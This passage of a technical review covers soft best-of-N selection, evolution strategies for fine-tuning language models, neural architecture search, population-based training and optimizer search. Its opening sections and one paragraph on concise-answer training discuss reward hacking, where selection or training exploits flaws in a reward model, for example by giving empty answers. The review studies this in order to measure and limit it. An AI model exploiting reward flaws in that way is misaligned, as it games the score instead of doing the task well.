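Several methods keep the reward model but rely less on its highest scores. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the score. At λ = 0, all responses are equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. At λ = 2, a response that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be picked. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and comes close to the theoretically best trade-off between score and divergence. Their program HedgeTune sets how strongly these methods select. It reduced reward hacking in their experiments, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of responses.

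Huang and colleagues developed InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that penalises making responses much more frequent than they were in the original model. It applies the penalty by accepting each sampled response with a suitable probability. They proved that, with a fixed penalty, the algorithm's performance guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples, N, grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-N, but rose and levelled off with InferenceTimePessimism.

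Research suggests that such methods help but do not fix the flaws in the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses ideas from curiosity-driven exploration to make best-of-N more cautious without retraining the reward model. It also cites earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers fixed N at 75 and tried four strengths of soft selection on 60 cases, with ten repetitions each. No strength was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding constraint violations under every type of error. The paper describes the benefit as modest.

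*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more favourable result for best-of-N. It covers scores whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, which includes some heavy tails but not power laws. For such scores, the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of ln N, so the paper concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe failures possible in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

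If the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, errors above a million occur once in 10^18 responses. Reinforcement learning could train a model to produce them once in 100,000 responses, which would raise its average score by at least 10 points while moving it only about 0.0003 nats from the original model. Best-of-N would need around 10^18 draws to find one. However, the paper's bound limits only the score, not the loss of quality. For many of the heavy tails it covers, Kwa and colleagues' theorem still applies, and quality can return to the average under strong enough selection.

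### Where to stop

No single value of N is safe for all reward models. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which best-of-N started to get worse above N = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often human annotators disagree. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the point at which performance peaked varied with the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of training data.

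Developers can instead estimate the curve for their own evaluator. They draw perhaps 1,000 candidates, score them all, and measure the true quality of each with a slower, more trustworthy test. The candidates' ranks determine how often each would win in a random subset of size N, so developers can use this one pool to calculate the winner's average quality for any N up to 1,000. They can then choose an N below the point where quality starts to fall. The estimate depends on only a few top candidates when N is near 1,000, and the pool provides no data for larger N.

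The shape of the error's tail is hard to measure this way. The heavy-tailed error in the first example has the same mean and standard deviation as the normal one. It exceeds four standard deviations in either direction for about six in 1,000 candidates, so more than half of samples of 100 would contain no such error. Measuring errors also requires knowing the true quality of the highest-scoring candidates, which are often the hardest to judge.

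Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. To look further into the tail, they used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring text, but found only moderate scores on extremely unlikely text. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.03 and require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, as much as best-of-N with N around 1.7 million. This is reassuring for that model, but there are more than 10^2000 possible texts, and a stronger search might find much higher scores. Light-tailed scores also do not rule out errors that depend on quality.

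If exploits make up a share p of the original model's responses, the chance that best-of-N selects an exploit is at most N·p, for any tail. When a careful check of 10,000 random responses finds no exploit, p is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The risk per prompt is then at most 0.3% at N = 10, but could be as high as 26% at N = 1,000. N should therefore be far smaller than the number of responses checked. This limit does not apply to evolutionary search, where offspring can inherit exploits that the original model would almost never have produced.

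## Evolving the weights of neural networks

Evolution strategies (ES) can train a neural network by perturbing its weights. Since 2025, several teams have used ES to improve language models with billions of weights, often with only about 30 candidates per step. Most researchers had believed for years that ES could not work for these models. The teams mostly started from models that had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text through gradient descent.

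### The evolution-strategies update

An ES run keeps one vector of weights, θ, as the parent. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw N random vectors ε₁, …, ε_N, each with one standard normal number for every weight.
2. Create N offspring with the weights θ + σεᵢ and measure their scores Rᵢ, usually called rewards.
3. Convert each reward to a z-score, Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_R)/σ_R, where μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards.
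4. Move the parent to θ + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

The noise scale σ sets how far the offspring are from the parent, and α sets the size of the parent's step. Suppose four offspring answer 50%, 52%, 48% and 50% of the questions correctly. Their z-scores are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, so the parent moves towards the perturbation that scored 52% and away from the one that scored 48%. The program then discards all four offspring. Each one only tests a direction, so none has to be good enough to replace the parent.

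Gradient descent has to store many intermediate results to calculate the gradient. ES uses less memory because it only runs the network and records a score. It doesn't have to store the perturbations either, since a random number generator can recreate each one from its seed.

### From small networks to language models

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that ES could train networks for games and control tasks about as well as reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that follow-up studies stayed at a few million weights. It cites a theoretical analysis in which the work needed to explore weight space grows with the square of the number of weights. It also puts the populations used in earlier work at 10,000 or more, though *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum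 of 1,440 for the 2017 work.

Qiu and colleagues applied ES to every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using N = 30. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. The researchers used the same settings for all ES runs but tuned them separately for each reinforcement learning run. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and for GRPO it shows the better of two variants.

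| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

These results show that ES works at this scale, but its lead over reinforcement learning may come from weak baselines. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the models with a different GRPO implementation. For Llama 3.2 1B, ES reached 15.2%, close to the earlier figure, while GRPO reached 37.6%, compared with 14.5% earlier. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, ES reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. Across four mathematics and reasoning tasks, GRPO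 scored higher than ES in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by 3 to 4 points.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B on four tasks, and 300 steps of ES beat GRPO on all of them, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods seem roughly equal in accuracy, and the ranking depends on the model and on how well the researchers tuned each method.

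Qiu and colleagues also report that models trained to give concise answers exploited flaws in the reward less under ES than under reinforcement learning. They explain that ES optimises the average reward of all the offspring, so an exploit that needs one precise setting of the weights adds little to that average. Averaging would not help against an exploit that survives small changes to the weights, such as giving an empty answer to every question.

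### EGGROLL's cheaper perturbations

Large populations are slow on graphics processors, which work fastest when many inputs pass through the same weights. With ordinary ES, every offspring has its own version of every weight matrix. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a version of ES that perturbs an m × n matrix by

E = (1/√r) · ABᵀ,

where A is a random m × r matrix and B a random n × r matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an ordinary perturbation consists of 16.8 million random numbers. With r = 1, A and B together have 8,192. The processor can multiply all inputs by the shared weights and then add a cheap correction for each offspring. For models with a billion weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

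Each perturbation has rank r, so it can change the matrix in only r independent ways. But the update adds up N perturbations, so its rank can be as high as Nr, or the size of the matrix if that is smaller. With r = 1, a population of 30 gives an update of rank at most 30, while a population of 4,096 can give a full-rank update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved how fast the noise has to shrink as models grow. In a model with d weights, a perturbation has a length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, written σ = o(d^(−1/2)), this length goes to zero. Fitness is then nearly linear between the parent and its offspring, and the ES update approaches the true gradient. If σ shrinks too slowly, the update can diverge. The condition only describes a trend, so it doesn't give the right σ for any particular model.

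The most ambitious experiment trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, which make ordinary gradient descent difficult. With populations of up to 1,048,576, the model's error on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a standard Transformer trained by gradient descent. However, the two models differed in architecture and number format, and a step with a million candidates takes far more computation than a gradient step on the same text. The experiment shows that ES can train a language model without pretraining, but not that it does so efficiently.

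### A tiny signal in a large step

With only 30 candidates, almost none of an ES step points in the useful direction. To see this, suppose the reward is linear, with gradient g. An offspring's reward then depends only on u, the part of its perturbation that lies along the gradient:

R(θ + σε) = R(θ) + σ‖g‖u.

Since u is a standard normal number, the z-score of each offspring is approximately its u. The update's movement along the gradient is therefore α times the average of u², which is α. The other d − 1 components of each perturbation have nothing to do with the reward. They partly cancel when the program averages N perturbations, and what remains has a length of about α√((d − 1)/N). The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is then

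α / √(α² + α²(d − 1)/N) ≈ √(N/(N + d)).

With N = 30 candidates per step and a billion weights, the cosine between the update and the gradient is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the weights move about 5,800 units perpendicular to the gradient for every unit along it. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 333 million candidates per step.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from a similar analysis that ES on all the weights is "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, and proposes searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task. But an update at a large angle to the gradient can still make progress. On a linear landscape, movement perpendicular to the gradient doesn't change the reward, and the reward rises by α‖g‖ per step regardless of the number of weights.

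Sideways movement costs something only where the landscape curves downwards. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, add curvature to the calculation. Leaving out noise in the rewards, and assuming that curvature hardly affects their spread, the expected gain per step is about

α‖g‖ − (α²/2N) · tr(Q).

Here tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If a thousand out of a billion directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, tr(Q) is 1,000, and the penalty is a millionth of what it would be if every direction had a curvature of 1. ES with a small population can therefore work in a space of a billion dimensions if the reward is flat in nearly all of them.

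There is good evidence that pretrained language models are like this. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that common pretrained models could learn new tasks about as well in a low-dimensional space as in the full space of weights. Hoy and colleagues compared the weights that ES and GRPO reached from the same starting model. The two changes were almost at right angles, yet models on the straight line between the two solutions were about as accurate as the solutions themselves. If the sideways part of the ES update had done much damage on these tasks, accuracy should have changed sharply along the line.

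### Good solutions near pretrained weights

ES would also be easier if many nearby weight settings were better than the current one. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common such settings are. They added random noise with σ = 0.005 to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models and calculated the share of perturbed models that beat the original by at least a given margin. Nearly all changes made the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) worse. The share of improvements rose steadily with model size, up to 32 billion weights.

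Most of the improved models were specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. This specialisation increased with model size.

They used these findings to build RandOpt, a form of best-of-N that samples random changes to a model's weights instead of sampling answers. It makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of the pretrained model, keeps the K copies that score best on the training questions, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With K = 50 and the same amount of training compute, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most comparisons.

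Part of this success comes from voting, which requires 50 times as much computation per answer. RandOpt therefore has an advantage in comparisons with a single answer from PPO or GRPO, although the researchers also tested ES with 50 votes. They also acknowledge that some of the gain comes from better formatting of answers. Even so, random guessing would have failed completely if useful changes had been as rare as in an untrained network.

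### Progress when every offspring is worse

A high density of good solutions explains how an ES run can begin, but not how it continues. Dailey and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model for 500 steps on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with N = 30 and σ = 0.001. At first, a substantial share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through, this share fell to zero or nearly zero, yet the parent kept improving. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had earlier suggested that this could happen in individual steps under idealised conditions.

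This can happen because the parent moves only about 9% as far as the perturbations move its offspring. The step size α was half of σ, and averaging 30 perturbations cancels much of their sideways movement. The drop in performance from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the parent's drop is less than 1% of an offspring's.

Suppose that moving a distance σ along the gradient adds 1 point and that an offspring's sideways movement subtracts 12. The best of 30 offspring gains about 2 points from its direction, so it ends up about 10 points below the parent. The update gains 0.5 points and loses 0.1, so the parent improves by 0.4. All the offspring lose nearly the same number of points from sideways movement because random vectors in such a large space have nearly the same length. The z-scores remove this shared loss and leave the differences between directions.

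With smaller perturbations (σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025), more of the Sudoku offspring beat the parent, but training progressed much more slowly. The reward has many small bumps, as when a tiny change in the weights flips the answer to one puzzle, and these act like measurement noise. If their standard deviation equals that of the real differences between offspring, the movement along the gradient falls to 71% of its noise-free value. Making σ ten times smaller then shrinks the real differences but not the bumps, and the movement falls to 10%.

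Dailey and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways:

- They measured 300 perturbations of each saved model at several sizes. Those that did comparatively well at a large size also tended to do well at a small one, so ranking bad offspring still reveals good directions.
- They replaced the average with the single best of 30 perturbations, shortened to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the full update. On a linear landscape, the average has a cosine with the gradient about 2.7 times as high as the best single perturbation.
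- They calculated updates with different population sizes on the Sudoku task. The gain per step levelled off at about N = 30, although larger populations continued to reduce the sideways movement. This fits the formula, in which a larger N reduces only the penalty.

The strongest effects came from scoring every offspring on the same 800 training problems at each step. The effect was weaker with smaller or changing batches because some offspring outscored the parent by luck.

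### Population size and reward design

The necessary population also depends on how the program turns answers into rewards. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a version of ES that tests each perturbation in both directions, ε and −ε, and uses the difference between the two rewards. Here N counts pairs. If the reward is the number of correct answers, a pair often ties and gives no information. For a batch of B questions, the chance of a tie is approximately

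q ≈ 1/√(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the answers that the two members of a pair get right. All N pairs tie with probability q^N. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model tied in 19% of pairs with 16 questions. Two pairs would both tie in only about 4% of steps, so ties cannot explain why training with N = 2 usually fails.

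The z-scores caused the failure. With two pairs, they are always +1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by one question or by ten. So if both perturbations helped, the program moves the model away from the less helpful one. Cho and Han trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and on a question-classification task, with three runs per setting. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed in every case. When they used the raw differences instead, no model collapsed, and all improved except the smallest on GSM8K, which was probably too weak at mathematics to begin with.

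An informative reward and a suitable update rule can reduce the number of candidates needed below 30, at least for models that can already do part of the task.

### Drift and forgetting

Sideways movement that costs nothing on the training task can still damage other abilities. In flat directions, nothing pulls the weights back, so ES takes a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derived the expected squared distance from the starting weights after T steps:

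α²Td/N

With the experiment's settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same sequence of tasks. Nearly all the movement under ES was therefore random drift, and a population four times as large would only halve that drift.

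The team trained the model on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of ES for each. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES but rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 steps per task, ES clearly damaged what the model had learned on earlier tasks.

Abdi and colleagues found a larger loss when they trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall, eventually by about 10%. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Developers could avoid part of this damage by stopping once accuracy on the new task no longer improves, but that accuracy doesn't show losses on other tasks.

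### Coverage of solutions

Other evidence suggests that ES preserves more of a model's abilities than reinforcement learning does. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared the methods by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with c correct answers among n samples, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

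The experiments covered models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning from about k = 2. With many samples, some untrained models beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but none beat the versions trained by ES. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat its most successful kinds of answer, which raises the chance that a single answer is correct but makes the answers less varied.

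Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that a mathematics model could solve before training but not afterwards. Across three benchmarks, there were 24 such problems after training with ES and 106 after reinforcement learning. The comparison used a publicly available model from another team, so differences in training data or settings may explain part of the gap. Most of the researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, which developed the ES method they tested.

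The results on forgetting and coverage are compatible because they concern different tasks. Hayes and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, while the losses on MMLU and HellaSwag were on tasks outside the training. Hoy and colleagues saw both patterns in one model. After training on Countdown, its answers to Countdown problems had changed by 0.21 nats of KL divergence under ES and 0.38 under GRPO. Across all four stages, however, the change on other tasks averaged 53% of the change on the trained task under ES and 23% under GRPO. The ratio varied widely between the three ES runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

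### How much depends on pretraining

Averaging many perturbations to find a direction does not require a pretrained model. Dailey and colleagues also trained a small image network from random weights with N = 16, and it improved even when its offspring were worse than the parent. But that network had only 60,000 weights, so by the cosine formula its updates were about 250 times better aligned with the gradient than those of a 7-billion-weight model with N = 30.

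At the scale of language models, small populations have succeeded only after pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch needed large populations. Gan and Isola showed the influence of pretraining in a toy experiment, where a small network saw the beginning of a curve and had to continue it. They perturbed the network 1,000 times in each of three conditions, one with no pretraining and two with different kinds of pretraining. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, they produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a straight test line well. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so there was little room for improvement.

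ES with 30 candidates therefore probably succeeds mostly because of pretraining, which gives a model the abilities that ES strengthens and puts its weights in a region where random changes do little harm to the trained task. The experiments do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size, because the larger models had also learned more during pretraining. A direct test would compare ES on networks of the same size after different amounts of pretraining.

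## Searching for architectures, hyperparameters and training algorithms

To score an architecture, researchers first have to train a network that uses it. The same goes for hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each gradient step), and for optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. By contrast, an evolution strategy can score a perturbed language model without further training, by running it on some questions. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gives four hours as the time needed to fully train one small image network on a graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, 20,000 candidates would keep one GPU busy for about nine years.

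Most searches therefore replace full training with a test that takes less compute. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) lists several, such as training for fewer epochs, altering the data, or predicting the result with another model. Researchers can also shrink the network or use weight sharing, in which they train one large network that contains every candidate architecture and score each candidate by running only its part. Li and Talwalkar estimate that evaluating an image architecture takes 19 minutes with partial training and less than one minute with weight sharing. As in an evaluation cascade, the faster test is useful only if it ranks candidates roughly as full training would.

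### Rank correlation

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of candidates that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, a randomly chosen pair of items has the same order in both rankings with probability (1 + τ)/2.

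Li and Talwalkar trained four architectures for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and recorded their test errors at two points:

| Architecture | Error after 100 epochs | Error after 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.63% (2nd) | 2.92% (2nd) |
| B | 7.67% (3rd) | 2.77% (1st) |
| C | 8.38% (4th) | 3.00% (3rd) |
| D | 7.51% (1st) | 3.05% (4th) |

Of the six pairs, only A–C and B–C kept their order, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. A search that stopped after 100 epochs would have returned D, the worst of the four.

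Even with full training, two runs can rank the same architectures differently. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, trained 32 random architectures twice with different random seeds and got a τ of 0.48, which means about a quarter of the pairs changed order. When they changed the depth of the networks instead, τ was 0.54. They take this as evidence that a ranking of shallow networks does not carry over to deep ones, but random variation alone could explain it, since changing only the seed gave a τ no higher.

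### Ageing evolution

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones. Each network consisted of repeated blocks called cells. People had fixed the overall arrangement, and the search chose the connections and operations inside two types of cell. A mutation rerouted one connection or replaced one operation.

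The search kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle, the program drew 25 at random, copied and mutated the most accurate one, trained the child and removed the oldest network in the population. Ordinary tournament selection would have removed a poor performer instead. Real and colleagues suspected that, under that rule, a network with a lucky score could survive for the whole run and produce many children. With ageing, every network disappears after 100 cycles, so an architecture can last only if its copies also score well when the program retrains them.

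With these settings, the most accurate network becomes a parent about 22 times before it is removed, if nothing overtakes it. The program left 5% of children unchanged, so about one of the network's children is an exact copy. Its architecture is therefore close to Eigen's error threshold, and a score inflated by luck would probably not last. On an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty, ageing did better than the ordinary method.

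Each search trained 20,000 small networks for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, which took 450 GPUs about a week. The researchers then enlarged the best 20 architectures and trained them for 600 epochs. The best of these, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, compared with 82.7% for a similar-sized network found by reinforcement learning. A version about five times larger reached 83.9%. In five runs of each method on CIFAR-10, evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and ended with similar accuracies, but evolution improved faster at first.

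### Random architectures as a baseline

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide architecture search into three parts: the space of possible architectures, the strategy for exploring it, and the method of estimating performance. The final network's high accuracy can come from any of these, or from how researchers trained it afterwards. Many early papers did little to separate these causes. Li and Talwalkar found that two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, had been compared with random searches of one to 24 architectures.

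Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search with a budget similar to that of DARTS. In the first, they briefly trained hundreds of random architectures, then repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training. In the second, they used weight sharing to pick the best of several thousand random architectures. They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, a collection of text. Models on Penn Treebank are scored by perplexity, which measures how badly they predict the next word.

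| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published result | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |

Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on text and came close to it on images. However, the table shows only the best runs of random search. A second run on text gave 56.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92%.

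*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used an even weaker baseline, a single random architecture, and repeated the comparison ten times. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.44% accuracy, compared with 96.62% for DARTS, 96.79% for ENAS and 96.86% for a third method, NAO. On text, only ENAS had a better average than the random architectures, and the margin was not significant. The paper concludes that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling, but its own tests show that ENAS and NAO made statistically significant gains on CIFAR-10, though of less than half a percentage point.

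The search space explains why random architectures do so well. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the space that DARTS searches, and all had accuracies between 96.18% and 97.56%. The best was 0.53 points above the average. Judging by how much accuracy changes between seeds, about a quarter of the variance is noise, so by the shrinkage formula the best one's true lead is about 0.4 points. Even perfect selection from these 214 could therefore gain very little. They also replaced the available operations with worse ones, which lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points. Changes to the training procedure, such as longer training and altered copies of the images, raised it by more than 3 points.

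Yang and colleagues also tested eight search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the architectures a method found were worse on average than random ones. The designers of these methods had mostly tuned them on CIFAR-10, and results varied more on the other datasets.

But search can help when the space contains large differences and the ranking is accurate. Yu and colleagues showed this with NASBench-101, a database of 423,624 architectures and their accuracies. Weight sharing ranked samples of them with a τ of only 0.195. With those rankings, ENAS had a 7% chance of beating a random search of the same size. Using the recorded accuracies instead raised its chance to 90%, and raised NAO's from 62% to 92%. The search strategies were the same, so the poor ranking had been the main obstacle. This also helps explain why evolution beat random search in Real and colleagues'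 experiment, where every candidate had its own training run.

A search can still benefit from a weak ranking by testing many candidates. If quality and quick scores are normally distributed, a τ of 0.195 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.3. The top-scoring of 5,000 candidates would then be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. But fully training just five random architectures and keeping the best gives about the same gain. By Li and Talwalkar's figures, that takes 20 GPU hours instead of 67.

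Searches in 2026 still combine a test that uses little compute with one that uses more. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an automated planner proposes 10 to 20 design choices with four to eight options each, which gives at least a million combinations. The search tries at most 160 of them in shortened training runs and then fully trains the best eight.

### Population-based training

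Population-based training searches for hyperparameters while the networks are learning, so it does not have to start each candidate from scratch. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

1. Start several networks in parallel, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each one by gradient descent for a set number of steps.
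3. Measure each network's performance on the quality that matters, such as the score in a game, even if it is not differentiable.
4. Let a network that is doing poorly copy the weights and hyperparameters of a better one. The researchers call this step "exploit".
5. Change the copied hyperparameters at random, which they call "explore", and return to step 2.

The whole search takes about as long as one training run, given enough processors. It can also find a schedule, in which the hyperparameters change during training. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the task of maximising

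Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²),

starting from a = b = 0.9. One hyperparameter setting trains only a, and another trains only b. Either setting alone ends at Q = 0.39. A network that trains with the first and then continues with the second reaches the maximum of 1.2.

The researchers reported that, with population based training, game-playing agents learned faster and performed better at the end of training, and that machine translation results matched or beat those from carefully tuned schedules. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) later used the method to train WaveNet, a model that synthesises human speech.

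Jaderberg and colleagues call their method "inherently greedy" because it favours settings that improve performance early. Suppose network A, with a small learning rate, reaches 60% accuracy by the first comparison but would never exceed 63%. Network B, with a larger learning rate, reaches only 55% by then but would end at 72%. At the first comparison, B copies A's weights and learning rate, so the better setting is lost. The random changes in step 5 could raise the learning rate again. But if a higher rate lowers accuracy at first, the next comparison will probably remove it, much as the (1+1) algorithm rejects every child that lands in the gap of a Jump function. Longer intervals between comparisons reduce this problem but leave fewer opportunities to adjust the settings.

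### The Lion optimizer

The gap between the quick test and the intended use was even larger in the search for a better optimizer. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved short programs that calculate weight changes from gradients. They could score a program within 20 minutes on one chip by training a small network. The networks they wanted to improve needed more than 10,000 times as much computation.

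Random candidates were no use here, unlike in architecture search, because the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer. Chen and colleagues therefore filled the initial population with copies of AdamW and used ageing evolution, with mutations that inserted, deleted or altered one statement. They kept statements that had no effect on the result, because these could become useful after further mutations. By the end of a run, about 70% of statements had no effect. The search reused the scores of earlier candidates for equivalent new ones, which reduced the computation needed about tenfold.

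Candidates then had to pass a series of tests on larger tasks. In one example, the larger task was about 500 times the size of the original. The researchers often saw what they call meta-overfitting, where scores on the small task kept rising while performance on the larger one fell. In about half of 50 runs, this happened early. Runs in which it happened later tended to produce programs that worked better on the larger task. Finally, the researchers simplified the most promising program, for example by removing an arcsine function, and called the result Lion:

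u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients and η the learning rate. The term λw pulls weights towards zero. Apart from this term, every weight moves by the same amount in each step. Lion stores one extra number per weight, whereas AdamW stores two.

Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one type of network by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation for pretraining on another image dataset by up to a factor of five. Google also used it in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. These results show that a search on small tasks can produce an algorithm that works on much larger ones, at least after selection on intermediate tasks. But Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between Lion and AdamW on some large language and image-text datasets, and Lion's advantage was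 smaller when each training step used fewer than 64 examples. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, says that optimizers found on small tasks need especially careful validation across model sizes.

### Language models as hyperparameter tuners

A language model can suggest settings from what it knows about training networks, instead of mutating them at random. Andrej Karpathy's program *autoresearch* lets a language-model agent edit the training code of a small language model with about 50 million weights. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with older methods. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. The score was the model's error on new text, measured in bits per byte, and it started at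 about 0.991.

One of the older methods, CMA-ES, is an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of changes tend to help. Another, TPE, estimates where good and bad settings lie and samples from the promising regions. Both could adjust 14 hyperparameters but not change the code. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which a language model can override 30% of CMA-ES's proposals.

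| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing by Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
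| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

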